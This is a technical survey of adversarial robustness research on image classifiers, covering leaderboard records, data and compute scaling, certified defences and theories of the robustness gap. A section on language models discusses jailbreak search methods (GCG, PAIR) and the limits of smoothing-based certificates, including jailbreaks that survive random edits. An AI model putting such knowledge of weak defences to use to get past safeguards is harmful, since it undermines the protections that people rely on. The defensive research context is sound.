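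Something similar had happened in 2021. A defence that added a "stable neural ODE" (a layer defined by a differential equation) to Rebuffi and colleagues' model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by nearly five points. Attacks built against the original model and then applied to the defended one cut this to 64.20%, below the 66.56% the original model scored without the layer. RobustBench counts the lower figure in both cases, so neither model leads its list, though both would have set records on their AutoAttack scores alone.

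### Where the gains came from

The effect of training methods is easiest to see on a fixed network trained without extra images, and WideResNet-34-10 has enough leaderboard entries for this comparison. Its robust accuracy was 44.04% in 2017 and rose to 53.08% with TRADES in 2019. In 2020, adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the image during training, raised it to 56.17%. The best later method reached 58.04% in 2022, and two entries from 2024 scored 57.30% and 57.09%. Better methods therefore added about twelve points in the first three years and about two in the next four.

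Larger networks don't change this. At the end of 2020, the best RobustBench score without extra training images was 57.14%, from a 267-million-weight network by Gowal and colleagues. By April 2026 it was 58.09%. The pattern is the same on a smaller network in *Robust Alignment* (2026), where the 2020 weight-perturbation method scored 50.09% and a method published in 2023 scored 49.40%.

Some of the early gains from new methods came from stopping training at the right time. Robey illustrates this with an 18-layer network. After 100 passes through the training images, the program reduces the size of its weight updates, and robust accuracy on the test set jumps. Accuracy then declines as training continues, because the network fits the attacked training images too closely, a problem called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*,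 found that stopping at the peak let plain adversarial training match nearly all the newer methods of the time. Leaderboard scores fit their claim fairly well. Their model, trained with Mądry and colleagues' objective and early stopping, scores 53.42%, against 53.08% for TRADES, though it had the advantage of a network twice as wide.

Overfitting suggests that the network has too few pictures for the job, and this is where the largest later gains came from. The WideResNet-70-16 appears on the leaderboard with several different sets of training pictures:

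| Extra pictures | Work | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| real, from outside CIFAR-10 | Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated | Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated, by a better diffusion model | Wang and colleagues (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

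These teams also differed in smaller training choices, so the pictures don't explain all of the differences. Still, the top and bottom rows are 13.6 points apart, and every row uses the same network. The last two rows are the most informative. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but Wang and colleagues' model scored 4.6 points higher with half as many distinct pictures. The quality of the generated pictures seems to have mattered more than the number.

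Generated pictures help by adding variety, even though these generators learned from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images and can't add information that those images lack. A network can memorise 50,000 pictures but can't easily memorise 50 million. Wu and colleagues tested this by varying the share of generated pictures while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with no generated pictures, 62.63% when they made up a tenth of the training set, and 73.77% when they made up nine tenths. With generated pictures only, it was slightly lower, at 73.56%. These figures are all somewhat too high because they come from a 40-step attack that is weaker than AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues also did not stop training early, so overfitting probably lowered the score with no generated pictures.

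Larger networks help mainly when there are enough training images. Without extra images, Gowal and colleagues gained 0.3 points of robust accuracy by going from a WideResNet-34-20 to the deeper 70-16. With real images from outside the dataset, going from 36 million weights to 267 million gained them 3.1 points. A small network with good data can also beat a much larger one without it. An 18-layer network trained on 100 million generated images scored 58.50%, more than the 267-million-weight network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

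The type of network has mattered less, although that may be changing. Vision transformers cut a picture into small patches and learn which patches to compare with one another. Earlier ones lagged behind WideResNets on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a lack of data. Using Wang and colleagues' pictures and the same number of passes, their transformer with 85 million weights scored 71.31%, against 70.69% for the WideResNet with three times as many weights.

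### What the last points cost

Bartoldson and colleagues found that training one of these WideResNets takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues' record model has 267 million weights and was trained on 100 million images, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues' model was trained on 500 million images and needed about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, seven times as many, and it scored 3.0 points higher in robust accuracy.

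The first 0.9 of those points needed no extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Wang and colleagues to train a network with only 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Earlier teams had used networks that were too big for the amount of data they trained them on. The other 2.1 points took the sevenfold increase in computation.

Wu and colleagues' results look similar. Their largest transformer scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes and about 75% after 10,000, so five times the computation added about 2.8 points. At the speed they report, the longer run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

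The formula Bartoldson and colleagues use to estimate the training compute of Llama 7B, a 2023 language model from Meta, gives about 4 × 10²² operations. Training their record-setting CIFAR-10 model took roughly a thirtieth of that and used 300 million distinct generated images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set.

### Whether progress stalled

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has plateaued among methods that train only on the dataset's own images, with the best score moving by less than a point since 2020. Whether the overall record has also plateaued depends on the period considered.

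Going by the dates on the leaderboard, the best new defence of each year reached a robust accuracy of 44.04% in 2018, 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 66.56% in 2021, 65.79% in 2022 and 71.07% in 2023. The record climbed steeply until 2020 but rose by only 0.7 points over the next two years, so at the end of 2022 it would have been reasonable to conclude that progress had stalled. In early 2023, a single paper by Wang and colleagues added four points, mostly because of improvements in image generators, which nobody had designed with adversarial robustness in mind.

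Averaged over longer periods, progress slowed. Record robust accuracy rose by about 6.5 points a year from mid-2017 to October 2020, then by about 2 points a year until Wu and colleagues' paper in early 2025. The slowdown is milder when measured by the share of pictures that the best model got wrong under attack, which fell by about 14% a year in the earlier period (from 56% to 34%) and by about 7% a year in the later one (from 34% to 25%). This failure rate is probably the fairer measure, since a model at 70% accuracy has fewer points left to gain than a model at 44%.

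The gap between clean and robust accuracy has narrowed more slowly than the rise in robust accuracy suggests. The 2017 model lost 43 points under attack, and the 2020 record-holder lost 25. Bartoldson and colleagues' model lost 20, and Wu and colleagues' model lost 21 because its clean accuracy rose more than its robust accuracy did. Five years of work after 2020 narrowed the gap by only 4 or 5 points, about as much as several months of work had before then.

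The leaderboard's top score hasn't changed since 2024, but this is weak evidence of a limit because people may have stopped submitting models. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 list had no entries dated after 2024 and was missing the higher score from 2025. RobustBench's top score for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, has stood for longer. It is 42.66%, from Wang and colleagues' 2023 model, although Wu and colleagues report 44.07% from their own test.

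ImageNet is a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual budget there is 4/255, so the scores can't be compared directly with those on CIFAR-10. In the tables on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, the best ImageNet model of 2019 scores 29.22% and the best of 2020 scores 38.14%. The best score reached 47.60% by 2022, a gain of more than nine points during the two years in which the CIFAR-10 record barely moved. A large transformer reached 59.56% in early 2023. Its successor at the end of that year reached 59.68%, with 78.62% clean accuracy, and nothing on the list has passed it. Larger training runs published elsewhere may have scored higher.

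## What can be proved about robustness, and for how many images

A better attack can lower a measured robust accuracy, but it can't overturn a proof. If a researcher proves that no change within the budget alters a classifier's label for a picture of a horse, every attack on that picture within that budget will fail, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

A proof for changes of up to 8 steps per number doesn't cover a change of 9 steps or a photograph shifted one pixel to the left. It also shows only that the label stays the same, not that the label is right. If a classifier calls a frog a truck, the proof can still hold, but the picture doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

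On CIFAR-10, researchers can certify about two thirds of the test images against small L2 changes, but only about a third against the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255. The L2 proofs mostly come from randomized smoothing and the L-infinity proofs from interval bound propagation.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the base classifier on every copy, and returns the most common label.

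The noise is Gaussian, so it changes each of the 3,072 numbers by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical change is about 64 of the 255 steps, and the noise as a whole has an L2 norm of about 13.9. An attacker's change with an L2 norm of 0.5 is tiny by comparison, so the attacked picture and the original produce nearly the same spread of noisy copies, and the votes can't differ by much.

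Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much they can differ. Suppose the base classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change with an L2 norm below R can alter the winner, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of the area under a bell curve lies. It is 0 when p is 50%, 1.28 when p is 90%, and 2.33 when p is 99%. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

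The proof considers every base classifier that gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies and finds the one that is easiest to fool. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change with an L2 norm of d cuts the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a change of 0.1 cuts the share from 90% to 81%, 0.2 cuts it to 69%, and 0.32 cuts it to 50%, where the label is about to lose its majority. Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

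Because the argument uses only p, it works for a network of any size or design, but it can't guarantee robustness beyond R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any change larger than R, some base classifier with the same p gives a different answer. A real network may well be robust beyond R, but that can't be proved from the vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and then 100,000 new ones to estimate its share. From that count they calculated a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence and put it into the formula. Each picture therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that is too large, so a test set of 10,000 could contain about ten wrong certificates.

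Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true share could be slightly below 100%. Its lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 99.993%, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, no picture can therefore have a certified radius above about 0.95, however robust the classifier is. A million samples would raise this maximum only to about 1.09.

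More noise raises the largest certifiable radius faster, but the base classifier then has to recognise heavily corrupted images. The choice of σ therefore trades accuracy at small radii against accuracy at large ones.

### Diffusion denoisers and the L2 record

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures because it saw none in training. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and colleagues, instead kept an ordinary classifier and put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it.

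Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, which is already trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. They combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier without further training. The classifier alone got 97.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, and the smoothed version got 88.1% with σ = 0.25.

The denoiser ran only once per copy. Running all its usual steps gives sharper pictures, but it invents some of the detail, and that detail can belong to a different class. A single step gives a blurry picture that is mostly faithful to the original.

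To test why diffusion models beat purpose-built denoisers, Carlini and colleagues also trained seven denoisers on different ranges of noise. At σ = 0.5, the classifier got 60.1% of pictures right with a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range used for diffusion models, so training on other noise levels evidently helps.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two L2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets, using figures collected by Carlini and colleagues. Clean accuracy differs between columns because each score uses the best noise level for that radius. Lecuyer and colleagues published the first certificates based on added noise, with a much looser bound. Salman and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training for the base classifier. Horváth and colleagues (2022) combined the outputs of several base classifiers.

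| Year | Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Lecuyer and colleagues | 2.0% (44.0%) | – |
| 2019 | Cohen and colleagues | 43.0% (75.0%) | 22.0% (66.0%) |
| 2019 | Salman and colleagues | 57.6% (75.6%) | 38.3% (57.4%) |
| 2019 | Salman and colleagues, with extra pictures | 63.4% (80.1%) | 39.6% (62.2%) |
| 2022 | Horváth and colleagues | 60.4% (76.8%) | 38.8% (52.4%) |
| 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, ready-made models | 63.0% (88.1%) | 32.1% (77.0%) |
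| 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, classifier tuned on denoised pictures | 65.5% (91.2%) | 35.5% (81.5%) |

At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 2% to 63.4% in papers from a single year, and the next three years added about two points. The diffusion denoiser mainly improved clean accuracy, by eleven points. At a radius of 1.0 it did worse than the best methods of 2019, probably because heavier noise makes the denoiser add more detail that wasn't in the original image. Some of the gain came from the classifier, which had been trained on a much larger collection of photographs. But a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 still reached 63.8% certified accuracy at 0.5 after tuning, so the denoiser accounts for most of the gain.

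Work since then has made smaller improvements. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify images in which the denoiser has invented content, and leaves them out when fine-tuning the classifier. The paper reports the best certified accuracy of any denoiser-based method at every L2 radius.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses the trade-off between small and large radii by using a second network to choose the noise level for each picture. That choice needs its own certificate, since an attacker could otherwise change the noise level instead of the label. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the noise level and the label. The system certified 45.27% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 17.84% at 1.25. Smoothing an untuned classifier with a fixed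 σ of 0.25 certified 57.02% at 0.5 and nothing at 1.0. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per picture and Carlini and colleagues used 100,000, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

These certificates take far more computation than ordinary classification, which needs only one run of the model per picture. Carlini and colleagues' pair of models processed 825 pictures a second on a data-centre graphics chip, so the 100,000 noisy copies used to certify one picture take about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test pictures takes one chip about two weeks.

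Predicting a label without computing a radius takes much less work, because a hundred copies can be enough to find the winner. But the program has to abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which can't alter the winner but can push the vote close to a tie, so the program often gives no answer. Strictly, the guarantee applies to the result of an unlimited number of votes, which no deployed system can collect.

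### Why L2 proofs rarely reach the standard budget

An L2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the entire standard L-infinity budget, because that is the L2 norm of the largest change the budget allows. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to give the same label to all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies of an image. With σ = 1.0, it would have to give the same label to about 96% of the copies, but at that noise level the ready-made models in Sun and colleagues' comparison labelled only 48% of images correctly even without an attack. The best system in that comparison certified 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75.

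An L2 radius of 0.5 also covers every change of up to 2/255 per number, since changing every number in the image by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues' 65.5% therefore also holds, with the same statistical confidence, for an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard size.

### Interval bounds and certified training

Interval bound propagation works directly in L-infinity. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of every number in each layer in turn, through to the output. If the lowest score in the range for "horse" is above the highest score in the range for every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

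Each layer needs only simple arithmetic on the centre μ and half-width r of each range. When a layer multiplies by weights W and adds b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, usually comes next, and the program applies it to both ends of the range.

The ranges always include every possible value, but they are usually wider than necessary. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and another computes x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The next layer adds them, and the program gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4. But the sum is 2x₁, which can only lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The first unit reaches its maximum when x₂ is high and the second when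 x₂ is low, and the program allows both at once. If the score has to stay above 0.7 for the label to hold, the label cannot change, but the proof fails. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, and in an ordinary deep network the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

Exact methods avoid the slack by splitting the problem into cases. When a ReLU's input range includes zero, the unit might be on or off, so the program examines each possibility separately, then splits again at the next such unit. The number of cases can double each time. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance quickly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that despite steady progress, these programs still can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

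Certified training changes the network so that a proof becomes possible. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst image an attack finds, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimizes the loss on the worst outputs the intervals allow, which may be higher, and this makes the network's intervals narrower.

Some bounds are tighter than interval bounds, but training on them works less well. De Palma attributes this to the smoother loss that intervals produce, which is easier to minimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval propagation as the core of every recent leading method.

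Training with the interval loss lowers accuracy on clean images. The loss penalises a network for outputs that no permitted image could produce, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to make the network respond less to everything. In an earlier certified method, from 2018, training made many of the weights exactly zero.

Newer methods reduce the price by mixing the two kinds of loss. MTL-IBP, from 2024, uses

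loss = α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss)

with α setting the balance. SABR, from 2023, runs an attack to find a bad point within the budget and then passes only a small box around that point through the layers. The training loss is then no longer a true upper bound, so an exact program has to do the proving after training.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved little at 8/255. The 2018 paper that introduced large-scale interval training reported about 32%, with clean accuracy of about 49%. MTL-IBP reached about 35% and 53%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods on equal terms, with 300 trials each, and concluded that progress at larger perturbation budgets "has stalled". Retuning at 8/255 mostly raised clean accuracy and left certified accuracy unchanged. The original interval method was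 still among the best for those who prioritized clean accuracy. At 2/255, where MTL-IBP certifies about 63% of images with 80% clean accuracy, retuning SABR raised both its clean and certified accuracy by more than a percentage point.

Even these modest figures are somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using test-set scores. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on held-out training pictures instead, every method did worse. The certificate for each picture is still sound, but the reported accuracy overstates how many new pictures would receive one.

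The following table compares these certified models with the best models that researchers have tested only by attack.

| Budget | Certified model | Certified accuracy | Its clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues, tuned | 65.5% | 91.2% | about 85% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | about 35% | about 53% | 73.71% |

Certified accuracy is about 20 points lower than accuracy under attack in L2 and nearly 40 points lower in L-infinity. The certified L-infinity model classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than the best attack-tested model does under attack.

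De Palma tried to narrow this gap by training the certified network to imitate the internal signals of an adversarially trained one. The resulting networks had better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy than earlier ones, and much higher certified accuracy than the network they imitated. De Palma still calls the gap between certified and empirical robustness "ever-present".

### Certificates for language models

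Several groups have adapted smoothing to language models. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded. Jailbreak prompts found by automated search often depend on an exact string of characters, so random changes tend to break them.

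Its certificate depends on the assumption that a jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds. The paper tested prompts from GCG, which uses gradients to search for an effective string, and from PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language. Success rates fell steadily as more characters changed, instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with some minimum probability once k characters have changed, and derives a weaker guarantee.

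SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how particular attacks behave, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the attack except its size. SmoothLLM's certificate therefore doesn't cover a jailbreak that survives random spelling changes, such as a persuasive story.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the image case. It draws many random subsets of the prompt's meaningful tokens (words or pieces of words), gets a decision from the model on each subset, and takes a vote. The certificate guarantees that the voted decision stays the same if an attacker changes up to R tokens in any way, because many of the subsets contain none of the changed tokens.

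Suppose a prompt has 100 such tokens and each subset contains ten of them. If an attacker changes four tokens, 65% of the subsets contain none of the four. If the model decided correctly on 90% of the subsets before the attack, then in the worst case its decisions on the other 35% all switch from right to wrong. That leaves 55% correct, which is still a majority. With five changed tokens the worst case is 48%, so in this example the certificate covers at most four changed tokens out of 100. If each subset contained the whole prompt, the certificate would cover no changes. Smaller subsets would let it cover more, but the model would see less of each prompt and make more mistakes.

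This proof holds against any edit of four tokens, but attackers can write a new prompt instead of changing a few words in one that the model handles correctly, and there is no agreed limit on how different the new prompt may be. The proof also doesn't show that the model's original decision was correct. If the model already complies with a harmful request, the proof only shows that it will still comply after small edits.

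Models that read pictures as well as text include an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers for the language model, and the image proofs apply more directly to this part. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) smoothed the encoder and proved a minimum similarity between its output before and after any change to the picture below a certain L2 norm. From this they derive a guaranteed answer for tasks that compare such outputs, like matching pictures to captions. They have no proof for the text that a full language model writes in response, though they found large improvements when they tested the defence against attacks. Their certificate also doesn't cover changes to the text prompt.

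## Why robust accuracy stays below clean accuracy

The record model by Bartoldson and colleagues labels 93.68% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly before an attack and 73.71% after it. Researchers disagree about the cause of this 20-point gap, and each explanation implies a different remedy. More pictures should close the gap if networks were trained on too few, but no amount of data will if robustness conflicts with accuracy. Other researchers attribute the gap to the faint patterns that networks learn from ordinary pictures, or to the huge range of inputs that a network classifies as, say, a cat.

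### Too few training pictures

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that an adversarially trained network could fit the CIFAR-10 training pictures almost perfectly, even under attack, but got only 47% of attacked test pictures right. It got about 87% of unaltered test pictures right, so its ability to recognise pictures carried over to new ones, but much of its robustness did not.

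One model of the gap between robust and clean accuracy is simple enough for exact proofs. Each picture in it is a list of d numbers. One class has the average picture θ and the other has −θ, with entries of size about 1. Every picture is its class average plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The noise can hide the class in any single number, but the class can still be identified from all d numbers together.

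One training example is then enough for 99% accuracy. The classifier multiplies each number in a new picture by the matching number in the example, adds up the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The class averages contribute about d to the total, and the noise mostly cancels.

The noise doesn't cancel under attack. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the attacker lowers the total by roughly ε × σ × d, which exceeds d once σ is larger than 1/ε. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the defender needs about ε²σ² examples, which at the highest noise level is proportional to ε²√d.

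Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples is enough, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier gets about half of the attacked pictures wrong, which is no better than guessing. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, but the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and so doesn't show how many pictures CIFAR-10 would need.

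The penalty depends on the kind of data. In their other model, every number is either +1 or −1, roughly like the black and white pixels of MNIST digits. Rounding each number to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well as accuracy. Adding a layer that did something similar made a network nearly as robust as the best of the time on MNIST at ε = 0.1, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours take many values in between.

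*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves a lower bound of this kind for classes that a flat boundary separates by a margin. Ordinary learning on such data needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with d, so overlap between the classes doesn't explain why robust learning needs more.

The data explanation has the best predictive record so far, since extra training images brought the largest gains in robust accuracy after 2020. Those gains don't show whether enough data would close the whole gap with clean accuracy.

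### A conflict with clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which a gap between clean and robust accuracy remains even with infinite data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong cue that matches the label 95% of the time, and d weak cues. Each weak cue is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

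With 10,000 weak cues and η = 0.03, a single weak cue points to the right label only 51% of the time, but their average does so 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on that average. An attacker who can shift every cue by 0.06 can change each weak cue's lean toward the right label from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong cue, which is always +1 or −1.

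"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" analyzes a classification task with one strong cue, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak cues that an attacker can reverse. The paper proves that any classifier that errs on a share δ of ordinary examples in this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% under attack, and one with 96% can't exceed 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue gets 95% with or without an attack.

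This helps explain why robust models have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. It explains less of the 20-point drop from a robust model's clean accuracy to its robust accuracy, because the best robust classifier in the toy case has no such drop. Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together since 2017. A strict trade-off may still exist at higher accuracies, but the record models evidently haven't reached it.

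*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in the toy case doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. Suppose the label is +1 but the strong cue is −1. After the attacker shifts the weak cues, every cue points to −1, and someone who knew the true probabilities would also answer −1. On this view, the attacker has changed the best answer, so the classifier hasn't made a mistake.

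### How far apart the classes are

Whether real pictures behave like the toy case depends partly on whether an attack can move a picture from one class into another. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance between every CIFAR-10 training picture and the nearest training picture with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212, or about 54 of the 255 steps, and the smallest from a test picture to a training picture of another class was 0.220. The standard attack budget is 8 steps.

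They also proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every picture correctly under every change of up to r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the attacked picture. The attack has moved the picture at most r from its own class, so by the triangle inequality it is still at least r from every other class. With classes 54 steps apart, r would be 27 steps, more than three times the budget.

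But the proof needs the distance to every possible picture in a class, and a real classifier has only its training pictures. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can be far from all other classes and even farther from the known pictures in its own, so a nearest-picture rule mislabels it no matter how well separated the classes are. Yang and colleagues themselves noted that a few thousand test pictures can't rule out closer pairs among pictures nobody collected. Such pairs do exist if attacked pictures count, because attacks on the 2024 record model turned some animals into what people saw as different animals, within 8 steps.

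If a classifier can be both robust and accurate, something must be preventing current training methods from producing one. Yang and colleagues found that the three most robust training methods they tested all produced networks that did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap and improved accuracy under attack for the two methods they tried it with. Schmidt and colleagues found the same failure to generalise, but they blamed the amount of data, whereas Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods.

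### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attackers exploit patterns that do help predict the label. They call any measurable property of an image a useful feature if it correlates with the label, and a robust feature if the correlation survives the worst change within the attacker's budget. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns faint patterns that predict "cat" as readily as it learns ears and tails. An attacker can reverse the faint patterns without changing anything a person would notice.

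"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on the CIFAR-10 training set. The researchers chose a random target label for each picture, changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave that label, and then relabeled the picture to match. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat", for instance, so to a person nearly all of the labels looked wrong. A new network trained on this set did well on the original test pictures with their correct labels. Only the small changes linked the training pictures to their new labels, so the changes toward "cat" must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

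In another experiment they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only what a robust network uses. For each original they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same response as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with good accuracy both with and without attacks. When they rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

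Two networks trained on similar pictures would learn similar patterns, which would also explain why a change to a picture designed to fool one network partly fools another, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. But the theory is mainly about ordinary training. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on such patterns, yet the best adversarially trained network still fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures.

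Ilyas and colleagues granted that there may be other causes, and later work has argued about how much their patterns explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small pieces of features people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether the patterns are useful in general, reasoning that a network should then be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights and involve no predictive pattern. A different network trained on the same data may not have those blind spots.

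### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed that networks are easy to fool because they assign far too many inputs to each class. They defined a network's "perceptual manifold" for cats as all the inputs that it classifies as a cat with more than 90% probability. The possible inputs include every list of 3,072 pixel values, even those that look like static.

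They then estimated how many dimensions this set has. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance of the sampled pictures in one of D directions. If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

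To sample the images that a network confidently classifies as cats, researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned "cat" a probability above 90%. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of images spans, was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary WideResNet, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. On ImageNet, it exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, gave similar figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a caption of random letters.

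A set that spreads in almost every direction passes close to every picture, so a photograph of a dog would always have an image classified as "cat" nearby. Randomly placed ellipsoids in the same 3,072-dimensional space illustrate this. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid averages about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072.

They tested 18 real networks from RobustBench. The more robust a model was, the fewer dimensions its sets had and the further they lay from random static. Even the most robust models' sets had about 250 dimensions, roughly 25 times as many as photographs have. In a few of these models' lowest-dimensional classes, the samples looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer, but most other samples looked like noise.

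This result supports less than the paper's title claims. The search starts from static and stops as soon as the network is confident. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the samples are still almost pure static. A million pictures of pure static would have a measured dimension of about 3,063, so an easily fooled network will measure about 3,060 whatever the shape of its "cat" set. Dimension and robustness would therefore correlate to some extent regardless, because both depend on how far a search has to move a picture.

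The 90% threshold could also make the robust sets look smaller. When robust networks label a CIFAR-10 picture correctly, they usually give that label only 60% to 70% probability, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. The threshold therefore leaves out most of what a robust network recognises as a cat but little of what an ordinary one does. Adjusting the threshold to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

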